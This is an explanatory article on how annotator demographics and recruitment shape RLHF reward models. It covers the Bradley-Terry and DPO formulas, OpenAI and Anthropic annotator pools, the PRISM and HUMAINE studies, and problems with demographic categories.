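# Annotator demographics and the preferences that reward models learn

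## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict which words come next from a very large body of text. At that stage it may continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on comparisons. A person, called an annotator, reads two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. These recorded choices are called preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from them to score any answer, and the developer tunes the language model to produce answers that score highly.

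Each annotator has a particular age, country, first language and employer. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system that set the pattern for much later work, learned from about 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that their procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people" rather than to human values at large. Researchers who study annotator demographics ask whether a different group would have produced a noticeably different model and, if so, through which part of the process.

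### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks a language model, "My landlord wants to raise my rent by a fifth. What can I do?" The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield two different answers. Answer A bluntly tells the user to check the lease, look up the local limit on rent increases, and refuse in writing. Answer B is three times as long and recommends a lawyer twice. An annotator who has never met the user reads both and picks A.

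The dataset records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not the annotator's reasons. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the annotator prefers one answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes an early eight-point scale of this kind. Before training, the developers reduced these ratings to a record of which answer was preferred. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives shown.

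To collect more comparisons per sitting, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Their preference data covered about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. Once it has learned from the comparisons, the annotators can go home. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the language model near its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it has already seen. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and answers, is

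r(answer) − β × log(tuned probability ÷ starting probability)

where r is the score, the two probabilities are those that the tuned and the starting model give the answer, and β sets the weight of the penalty. When another tenant asks about another rent increase, the tuned model leans a little towards bluntness. No annotator ever saw that tenant's question. This is how a few dozen people can affect answers to millions.

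### The formula and what it leaves out

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

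loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the rent example, suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The formula then gives a probability of sigmoid(−0.8), or 31 percent, that an annotator prefers A. The annotator did prefer A, so the loss is −log(0.31), about 1.17. If the annotator had preferred B, the loss would have been 0.37. Training shifts the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, here 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If the two scores could be adjusted directly with a step size of 0.5, A would rise to 0.745 and B would fall to 0.855. The predicted probability of A would then be 47 percent and the loss 0.75.

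A real reward model computes every answer's score from the same parameters, so the update that raises A's score also tends to raise the scores of similar answers, including blunt advice about tax or knee pain.

The formula takes in a prompt and two answers but has no term for the person who judged them. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Suppose 100 annotators judge the rent pair and 70 pick A. The loss is then smallest at a score gap of about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all 100 are torn and would each pick A seven times in ten, or 70 are tenants who always pick A and 30 are landlords who always pick B.

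A common fix, which Liu and colleagues also describe, gives each annotator a reliability factor that multiplies the score gap. This fix is limited because it still uses one set of scores for everybody, so an annotator with consistent but unusual tastes can look careless.

How much this matters depends on how much annotators disagree, and they disagree a fair amount. Pairs of InstructGPT annotators agreed about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted those choices about 72 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements must be slips or arbitrary choices between nearly equal answers, and others must reflect real differences in taste. Each comparison usually went to only one contractor, so the training data could seldom distinguish the two.

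Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model but keeps the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized objective above. For any given reward, the model that maximizes it has a known form: each answer's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Solving for r gives β × log(tuned probability ÷ starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the comparisons directly:

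loss = −log sigmoid(β log(tuned ÷ starting, chosen) − β log(tuned ÷ starting, rejected))

As for who is judging, DPO changes nothing. The same choices go in, and the annotator is still missing from the formula.

### Opinion or rulebook

The meaning of an annotator's choice depends on the question. An annotator asked "Which answer do you prefer?" gives an opinion, while one asked "Which answer better follows these guidelines?" applies somebody else's rules. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these the descriptive and prescriptive paradigms in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. To show how much the two can differ, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

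The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and their average agreement was 73.9 percent. The second group followed detailed guidelines and reached 93.7 percent. A third group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with only a short definition, and reached 72.5 percent. Agreement rose because the guidelines were detailed, since people who were told only that criteria exist still used their own views. Preference data probably cannot reach 94 percent this way, because it is much harder to write rules for "the better answer" to an open question than for hate speech.

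A good rulebook shifts influence from the annotators to its author. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that annotators' judgments are treated as "human preferences" while project managers or clients often decide which values come first. InstructGPT's annotators used their own judgment but followed written instructions, and the researchers settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were therefore aligning the model to their own preferences as well.

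Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, thinks such mixtures leave annotators unsure whose standard to apply. He distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature". The complaint that annotators do not resemble the public is, in Coyne's view, misplaced if they only extend the designers' judgment, but it is close to the most serious complaint one could make if they are there to report or represent the public's views. He finds that developers rarely defend a choice among the roles, or even distinguish them.

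### What AI judges leave to people

By 2026 much of the feedback in training comes from language models, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model then reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its picks train a reward model just as human picks would. In a newer variant, the AI judge grades each answer against a rubric, a checklist specific to that prompt. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without relying on anyone's preferences.

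Human judgment still enters, but earlier and later in the process. The developer usually chooses the principles, though Anthropic has also experimented with letting outside groups write them. Developers calibrate AI judges against human labels because the judges can be inconsistent and tend to favour their own answers. A few dozen people who provide these labels may influence far more comparisons than they could label by hand. People also evaluate the finished models, either as paid testers or as visitors to public sites such as Arena, where anyone can vote between two anonymous answers.

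Direct human comparisons are still used in training. Lambert reports that leading labs treat them as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI data behind the latest models. His rule of thumb is that human data has much noise and little bias, and AI feedback the reverse. However, the bias in human data is small only when measured against the preferences of the people who did the judging.

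*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents of six model families from five companies. The format of the annotation task was mostly documented, but the documents contained little about how the companies selected annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

Studies of annotators usually sort them into coarse demographic categories, such as "aged 55 and over" or "Asian". It is then easy to confuse the between-group difference, which is the gap between the average judgments of two categories, with within-group disagreement, which is the difference in judgment among people in the same category. An example with five imaginary annotators shows both. Each annotator judges four pairs of answers, and in every pair A is the blunt answer and B is the cautious one.

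| Annotator | Category | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 55 | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | under 55 | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | under 55 | A | B | A | B |
| 4 | 55 and over | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | 55 and over | A | B | B | B |

The younger annotators choose the blunt answer 7 times in 12 (58 percent) and the older ones 3 times in 8 (38 percent), a difference of about 21 percentage points. Age group helps predict the average choice here, but it hardly helps predict an individual's choices. Two younger annotators disagree in 4 of 12 possible pairings (33 percent), while a younger and an older one disagree in 7 of 24 (29 percent). Annotators 2 and 4 made identical choices despite being in different age groups.

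Krippendorff's alpha condenses the agreement of all five into one figure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Five annotators form ten pairs, so four comparisons give 40 pairs of choices, of which 12, or 30 percent, disagree. Two choices drawn at random from all 20, ten As and ten Bs, would differ with probability 100/190, or 53 percent. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.53, or 0.43. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

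Agreement looks much weaker after correcting for chance. Raw agreement in the example is 70 percent, which sounds high, but if chance agreement on a pair is one half, even InstructGPT's 73 percent would correspond to an alpha of only about 0.46.

The meaning of a low alpha also depends on whether annotators were applying a rulebook or giving their opinions. Under a rulebook, it means that the annotators misapplied the rules or that the rules were poor. When annotators give opinions, as Röttger and colleagues stress, it may reflect real differences in belief or plain error, and alpha alone is not enough to tell which. A single overall alpha is also not enough to tell whether the disagreement is between categories or within them.

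### Where the choice of people comes in

The choice of annotators can affect a reward model at four points. The first is recruitment. If nobody over 55 is in the pool, no later statistics can recover what they would have chosen. Second, the demographic categories, such as whether a person is recorded as "Asian" or as "Korean" or "Indian", determine which averages anyone can compute and which groups anyone can reweight. Third, the candidate set, which is the answers an annotator sees for one prompt, limits the preferences they can express. An annotator who likes bluntness can't show it when choosing between two cautious answers. Finally, the developer trains one reward on everyone's choices, regardless of who made them, so a pool of 70 tenants and 30 landlords produces a single score for each answer.

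## Who is recruited to judge the answers

Much of what is publicly known about the annotators behind commercial models dates from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described the people they had hired. The two companies recruited quite differently.

### OpenAI's contractors and Anthropic's crowdworkers

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice when an answer might offend or harm a particular group. They could not hire on demographic criteria "for legal reasons", so they used a screening test.

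Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers by quality, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement on the flagging and the ranking and a grade of 6 on the writing, but these cutoffs were soft and the final choice was subjective. The question about topics and cultural groups brought in some cultural variety, but the ranking test favoured people whose taste in answers already resembled the researchers'.

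The researchers also sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds, and 19 replied. The reported percentages work out to ten people who identified as Southeast Asian, six as White, three as Latinx, two as Black and one as East Asian, with some giving more than one answer. The nationality percentages are consistent with 18 replies, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Fourteen respondents were under 35 and one was over 55. Seventeen had a university degree, but none had a doctorate.

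The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so some of the ten "Southeast Asians" were probably Bangladeshis choosing the nearest label. Chalkidis gives the same 53 percent as the share of annotators based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is for ethnicity, not residence. The survey also lacks answers from about half the team, so a team of 40 could have included anywhere from one to 22 people aged 55 or over, although a number near the bottom of that range is much more plausible.

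Because the survey was anonymous, OpenAI presumably could not link a person's age or nationality to their comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues don't discuss this, but it would mean that nobody can use the InstructGPT data to check whether, say, the Filipino contractors preferred different answers from the American ones.

OpenAI's researchers checked whether InstructGPT also suited annotators whose judgments had not been used to train it. They hired a second team from the same vendors, skipped the screening test, and kept the team's judgments out of the training data. This team preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the first team did. Its members agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the first team. In a separate test, the researchers divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four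 groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6 percent.

This is mildly reassuring. A reward model can evidently predict the choices of people whose judgments it wasn't trained on almost as well as those of its own annotators. But everyone in both tests came through the same two vendors, and GPT-3 was a very weak baseline, since the original team preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85 percent of the time. Two groups can agree that InstructGPT beats GPT-3 and still disagree about how blunt advice to a tenant should be.

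Anthropic took a looser approach for the preference data it released in 2022, a set of about 160,000 comparisons that Chalkidis treats as the closest available documentation for the first Claude model. It mainly hired workers with a "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the most prolific ones. Later it added people from Upwork. It did not filter workers on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get diverse data and some wisdom of the crowd. All of these workers were in the United States, and 68 percent were White. Men and women were about equally represented, roughly 80 percent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had a degree.

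Dropping the agreement test does not make a pool of annotators representative. Choosing the most prolific workers favours people who have a lot of free time and tolerate repetitive screen work well, and nobody knows how their taste in answers compares with everyone else's.

### What later documents leave out

For each of the six model families, the table shows what Chalkidis found about how annotators were hired, selected and prepared. It covers releases up to August 2025.

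| Model family | Fullest account of the annotators | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 2022: about 40 contractors, screening test, survey of 19 | Nothing further |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022: US crowdworkers, with demographics | Outside platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Gemini (Google) | 2023: considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data work | Nothing further |
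| Llama (Meta) | 2023: tests of language skills and grasp of the guidelines | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the more detailed entries have gaps. Google did not specify whether its "certain" data work included preference comparisons. Meta may have tested only the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, not those who compared answers. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons for that model but did not publish the number or demographics of its annotators.

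Chalkidis suggests several reasons why companies now disclose less of this information. They may be protecting a competitive advantage. Their reports now concentrate on reasoning, tools and images, and there may be little new to report about human feedback. AI feedback has also replaced much of the human feedback. That last explanation would make the lack of disclosure less worrying, since it matters less who the annotators are if they do little of the work, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic did state for Claude 3, and similarly for Claude 4, that workers on outside platforms choose between model outputs. For GPT-5, Chalkidis could not establish whether OpenAI used human-collected data at all.

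*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Twelve of these concern how a company acquired its data. IBM met all twelve, Google and Meta four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI none. Two of the twelve directly concern annotators. One covers the instructions given to the people who produce data, and the other covers their pay, location and labour protections. OpenAI scored zero on both, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* on its o3 model from Stanford CRFM, the university research centre behind the index.

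None of the 100 indicators, as Wan and colleagues define them, covers annotators' age, gender, ethnicity or education. A company could therefore earn a perfect score while publishing less about who its annotators are than OpenAI published in 2022 about 19 of its own.

The average total score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. Participation is probably a more reliable measure. According to the project's website (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

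The evidence for 2026 is more limited but suggests the same. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a 2026 issue of a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic did say it used public, proprietary and model-generated data and tuned the model to follow values set out in a written constitution.

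### Selection before anyone records a category

Even if a developer published a complete demographic table, it would describe only the people who had made it through several filters during recruitment.

The first limit on who judges the answers is the recruitment platform. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried harder than most to recruit widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They hired 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for paid studies. Outside the United Kingdom and the United States, its workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. The researchers therefore set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of people, but they could run these only in countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. The final participants were born in 75 countries, but as a group they were still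 disproportionately White, Western and educated.

Language is another filter, since every PRISM participant had to speak English. In a country where people learn English mainly at school, this requirement also selects for schooling, and quotas by region or gender will not correct for that. InstructGPT's data had the same limitation, with about 96 percent of it in English.

Pay also affects who is recruited. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That is a modest wage in London but a good one in Nairobi, so the same advertisement probably attracts people from different parts of each city's income scale.

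Outsiders have to rely heavily on journalists to learn who produces commercial preference data. Chalkidis cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that companies outsource this work around the world, primarily to poorer countries, and found no acknowledgement of it in the developers' documents. If the reports are typical, the people judging answers for American users may often live in countries where landlords, doctors and the police behave quite differently from those in the United States. Only three of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality were American, which is consistent with the reports.

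Screening tests can change the mix of preferences among annotators even if nobody looks at a demographic form. Imagine that 100 people apply to judge answers like the two about the rent increase. Half share the researchers' preference for caution and would match their choice on 80 percent of test questions. The other half prefer bluntness and would match it on 65 percent. On a test of 20 questions with a pass mark of 15, which is OpenAI's 75 percent, about 40 of the applicants who prefer caution pass, and about 12 of those who prefer bluntness do. People who prefer bluntness fall from half of the applicants to less than a quarter of the annotators. If younger people are more likely to prefer bluntness, as in the five-annotator example, the test also makes the pool older.

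Researchers still have a good reason to screen, because some applicants who match only 65 percent of the time are careless or haven't understood the task, and including them adds noise. But researchers can't tell from the score alone whether an applicant is careless or is careful and has different tastes.

Developers have also begun hiring more specialists. Most people cannot tell whether a plausible proof or treatment plan written by a model is right. Even in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues generally told annotators to skip questions they lacked the expertise to answer. Wan and colleagues note that Turing and Mercor, which recruit professionals such as software engineers and lawyers, have begun supplying human data. None of the 19 people in the InstructGPT survey had a doctorate, but a pool hired for expertise would presumably include many people with one.

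It makes sense to ask a doctor which of two diagnoses is correct. But a doctor comparing two answers to a frightened patient is also judging how frank to be about the prognosis, how much to hedge, and whether to suggest seeing a doctor. A medical degree gives no special authority on these points, and patients may well feel differently. In Coyne's terms, an annotator hired to provide evidence about facts has also become a representative of the public, though nobody decided that this should happen. It is not publicly known how much preference data now comes from specialists.

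Recruitment can affect which questions are asked as well as how the answers are judged. Anthropic's annotators in 2022 wrote their own prompts, as did the participants in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted which topics people raised. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. About 11 percent of the associations they tested were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected by chance. Demographics therefore did predict topic choice, but most topics still attracted a mixture of people.

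### One group chooses for everyone

PRISM also includes an unusually direct test of whether it matters who the annotators are. Its participants wrote 8,011 opening prompts. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each one, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. Two subsets of participants, one British and one American, roughly matched their country's census in age, gender and ethnicity.

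Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group of these people choose the model that everyone else has to use. The group picks the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers used seven kinds of group. Four were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample, and the other three consisted of 100 men, 100 White people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. They drew many groups of each kind and recorded how well the chosen model served the whole sample and, separately, people who were not men, people who were not White, and people under 45.

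They measured this "welfare" in two ways. One is the average rating that the population gives the chosen model. The other is the probability that a member of the population rates that model highest when it appears among the opening replies.

To compare two kinds of group, Kirk and colleagues used a demanding standard called first-order stochastic dominance. Let F(t) be the share of draws in which welfare ends up at or below t. Groups of kind 1 dominate groups of kind 2 if

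F₁(t) ≤ F₂(t) for every t

In other words, whatever level of welfare one cares about, kind 1 is at least as likely to exceed it.

The smaller the group, the more often it chose a model that served the population badly, and larger groups appeared to dominate smaller ones from the same population. Groups drawn from one demographic category also tended to leave people outside that category worse off. In the American sample, 100 people drawn from everyone dominated 100 men when the researchers measured the welfare of the whole sample.

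For the American sample as a whole, groups of 100 White people appeared to make better choices than representative groups of the same size, but people who were not White were worse off when the White groups chose.

It may seem odd that an unrepresentative group can serve the whole population better than a representative one. An invented example shows one way it can happen. Suppose three quarters of a population is White, and there are only two models:

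| | Average rating, White people | Average rating, everyone else | Average rating, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 50 | 65.0 |
| Model Y | 66 | 60 | 64.5 |

Model X is better for the population by half a point, but White people rate it four points higher than the other model on average. If the difference between one person's two ratings typically varies by about 30 points, the average over 100 people varies by about 3. A White group of that size therefore picks X about 91 percent of the time, and a representative group picks it about 57 percent of the time. White groups choose the slightly better model for the population more reliably, but people who aren't White give the models those groups choose an average rating of about 51, compared with about 54 for the models that representative groups choose.

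Kirk and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their data, but the example shows why a good overall average is weak evidence that a pool of annotators serves everybody. When one category is a large majority, its preferences make up most of the average, so a pool drawn entirely from that category can score very well.

Better recruitment would not have solved the problem entirely, because no single model suited most people. Even the best choice for the American sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a person's favourite among the four opening replies, compared with 25 percent if people liked all four models equally. The figure could only be lower if people chose among all 21 models.

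A related analysis suggests that the preferred model depends a good deal on who happens to be sampled. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and ranked the models by their ratings, first place was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models. This result doesn't transfer directly to OpenAI's 40 contractors, because PRISM participants held only five or six conversations each, whereas InstructGPT's comparisons covered more than 800 prompts per contractor. With that much data from each person, a reward model can learn the tastes of those 40 people quite precisely, but it learns no more about anybody else.

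The PRISM experiment is the clearest evidence here that recruitment can change who benefits, but it differs considerably from how developers train models. Kirk and colleagues collected the ratings from English speakers in November and December 2023. The models they used have long since been replaced by newer ones and were instructed to limit each reply to 50 words. A national sample of roughly 300 people also includes fairly few non-White participants.

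The groups in the experiment chose among 21 finished models, and nobody trained a reward model on their ratings. A developer who trains on the same people's preferences can produce a different model, which might suit both White and non-White users better than any of the 21, or suit both worse. The results also depend on who counts as White, which the researchers had to decide because participants had described their ethnicity in their own words.

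## How annotators are sorted into categories and weighted

PRISM's participants gave 264 different descriptions of their ethnicity and 137 of their religion. Kirk and colleagues had let them answer in their own words because no preset list would suit a global survey. But the researchers needed a few groups for their statistical analysis, so they first had GPT-4-turbo sort the descriptions. It made some mistakes, such as classifying "american" as "white".

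Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand. If a description was ambiguous, they looked for an ethnicity in the person's Prolific profile, and if there was none, they chose "Prefer not to say". They agreed on 94 percent of the ethnicity cases and 96 percent of the religion cases before discussing the rest. This high agreement shows that the two researchers read the descriptions similarly, but the participants might have sorted themselves differently. Someone who wrote that they were an atheist but culturally Jewish would generally have counted as Jewish, because the researchers assigned people to whatever religion they mentioned.

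A fixed list of categories avoids this work. For its standard representative samples in both the UK and the US, Prolific sorts people into White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, following categories recommended by the British statistics office. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), an analysis of hate speech ratings, reduces annotators' race to two values and calls this a deliberate simplification. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that binary or coarse racial labels are common. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, papers on algorithmic fairness vary a lot in the racial categories they use and rarely justify the choice.

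### Different people under one label

In the UK census, "Asian" includes people who identify as Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi or Chinese. Most British Asians have South Asian roots, while people of Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese or Korean descent make up a much larger share of Asian Americans. An average for "Asian" annotators in London therefore covers a quite different mix of people from one in Los Angeles.

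Comparing datasets tends to make the labels even coarser. To compare PRISM with earlier feedback datasets, Kirk and colleagues had to put everyone into shared categories. They combined InstructGPT's ten "Southeast Asian" respondents and its one East Asian respondent into "Asian, 57.9 percent".

HUMAINE, a large comparison of language models by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used separate menus for the two countries:

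| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | Asian, Black, White, Other | Asian, African American, Hispanic, White |
| Politics | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrats, Greens, Reform UK | Democrat, Republican, Independent |

The British "Other" category presumably includes people of mixed, Arab and Latin American background, who may have little in common except that the first three labels don't fit them. A Colombian would be "Hispanic" in Miami and "Other" or "White" in London, even though their opinions about chatbots would be the same in both places.

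Researchers often use a category as a stand-in for experience, assuming, for example, that an immigrant will notice things in a post about immigration that other people miss. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested this with 104 people in the United States and Canada, who rated the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. For each topic, the researchers used Prolific's profile data to select one group with relevant experience and one without. The groups were very broad. For religion, they put Buddhists, Hindus and Muslims together. For gender, the "experienced" group included all women as well as gay, bisexual and non-binary people, so the other group contained only heterosexual men.

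People selected for their experience felt the posts were more relevant to their own lives, but they did not rate them as more harmful on average. The selection also missed some people with experience, since five of the 12 participants selected as lacking experience of the religious topic said they had it.

Some participants also had a short conversation with a chatbot about their lives before rating. Munir and colleagues examined the written explanations of 24 participants. Among those not selected for experience, 48 percent of explanations drew on the person's background after the conversation, compared with 10 percent without it. The aspect of their background that people drew on often differed from the one the researchers had selected on. For example, some explained their ratings of posts about gender by their class or the region where they grew up.

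With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in harm ratings. The researchers had also chosen posts likely to divide opinion, and the chatbot may have given people ideas they would not otherwise have had. Still, a profile entry appears to be a poor predictor of what someone will consider when they judge a particular text.

### Religion

Religion is difficult to handle even for a team that carefully recruits a balanced group of annotators. Rifat, Safir and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making*, studied a Bangladeshi research group that had collected YouTube comments about religious violence in Bangladesh and West Bengal. The group's three Hindu and three Muslim annotators all came from the same university's computer science department. The annotators scored comments from 0 (peaceful) to 4 (calls to kill or attack), using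 categories taken mostly from a 1990 paper on cultural violence.

The group had found the comments by searching for religious incidents, but its scheme had no category for religious content and no guidance on it. The project leaders had not added a "faith" category because they weren't sure how to validate one. Annotators read "May Allah destroy them" differently, and no rule covered whether a curse in the form of a prayer counted as violence. Some looked up Islamic terms on English-language websites. Rifat and colleagues found that religious language was a significant source of disagreement.

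The annotators' religion did not straightforwardly predict their judgments either. One Muslim woman gave a high violence score to a comment urging female journalists to wear the hijab, because she thought she had the right to decide what to wear. A Muslim woman who thinks the hijab is obligatory might well have scored it lower. Muslim annotators rated some comments offensive to Hindus as more violent than the Hindu annotators did, and Rifat and colleagues suggest they may have been overcompensating.

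Ahmed (2026), in *The disciplinary soul of AI*, draws a more sweeping conclusion from such research. He thinks annotation imposes a "narrow, secular, Western shape" on religious communities. He accepts the objection that every category loses something, but argues that religion is a special case because people in these communities use it to judge right and wrong. If so, omitting it distorts all the other judgments too.

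This seems plausible for comments about religious violence, but less so for most questions about spreadsheets. The evidence is thin. Rifat and colleagues studied six annotators in a student project, and nobody rescored the comments with a "faith" category to see whether the results changed. PRISM recorded religion, but its 1,500 participants included only 31 Muslims, five Hindus and four Sikhs, too few to reveal much about these groups.

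### HUMAINE's 22 groups

For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if demographics matter, but they released the data so others can check the analysis.

Each participant chose a topic and sent messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, first on four specific qualities and then overall. An algorithm chose the pairs of models whose outcome was most uncertain, since these comparisons were the most informative.

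The researchers used stratified sampling, recruiting separately from each category so that none ended up nearly empty. The menus in the table above produce ten American and twelve British groups, or strata. These overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The method gives reasonable precision for small minorities, but the participants as a whole do not resemble the population.

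If young Democrats prefer a certain model, it could be because they are young or because they are Democrats. To separate these effects, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model. Every language model gets a general score, plus an adjustment for each age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. The advantage of model A over model B for a given participant is

η = (score of A − score of B) + (1/√3) × (adjustments of A − adjustments of B)

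where "adjustments" means the sum of the three adjustments that apply to that participant. The probabilities are

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ Z, P(tie) = ν ÷ Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) ÷ Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

and ν determines how common ties are.

Suppose A's general score is 0.3 higher than B's and ν is 0.22. With no adjustments, A wins 58 percent of the time, loses 32 percent and ties the rest. Now suppose a participant's age-group adjustment is 0.4 lower for A than for B, their ethnicity adjustment is 0.1 higher for A, and their politics adjustment is the same for both. Then η is 0.3 − 0.3/√3, or 0.13, and A wins only 51 percent of the time.

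The model is hierarchical: it estimates all the adjustments together and pulls them towards zero unless the data are strong. This makes a small group less likely to look unusual by chance, but it also makes a small group with truly unusual tastes look more ordinary than it is.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.3 for ethnicities and 1.5 for political affiliations. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

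A shift of 2.8 places may be smaller than it sounds, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a slight change in taste could move them several places. Comparing the three kinds of category is probably more informative, and age clearly matters most among them. But the small figure for ethnicity is hard to interpret because the labels are as broad as "Asian" and "Other". If Indian and Chinese participants lean in opposite directions, their preferences will largely cancel out in the average.

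### Combinations of categories

HUMAINE's formula adds up separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics, with no term for a combination such as being both Asian and over 55. Suppose that 70 percent of younger Asian and older White participants prefer blunt answers, but only 40 percent of older Asian and younger White participants do. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 55 percent for both age groups and both ethnicities. An additive model would show no effect of age or ethnicity and would predict 55 percent for everyone.

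Petrova and colleagues examined this problem in an appendix. They took two kinds of category at a time, such as age and politics, and calculated how often people in each combination declared a tie. They then compared that rate with the one expected from adding the two separate effects. The combination of age and politics accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in tie rates in the US, while the combination of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50 percent in the UK.

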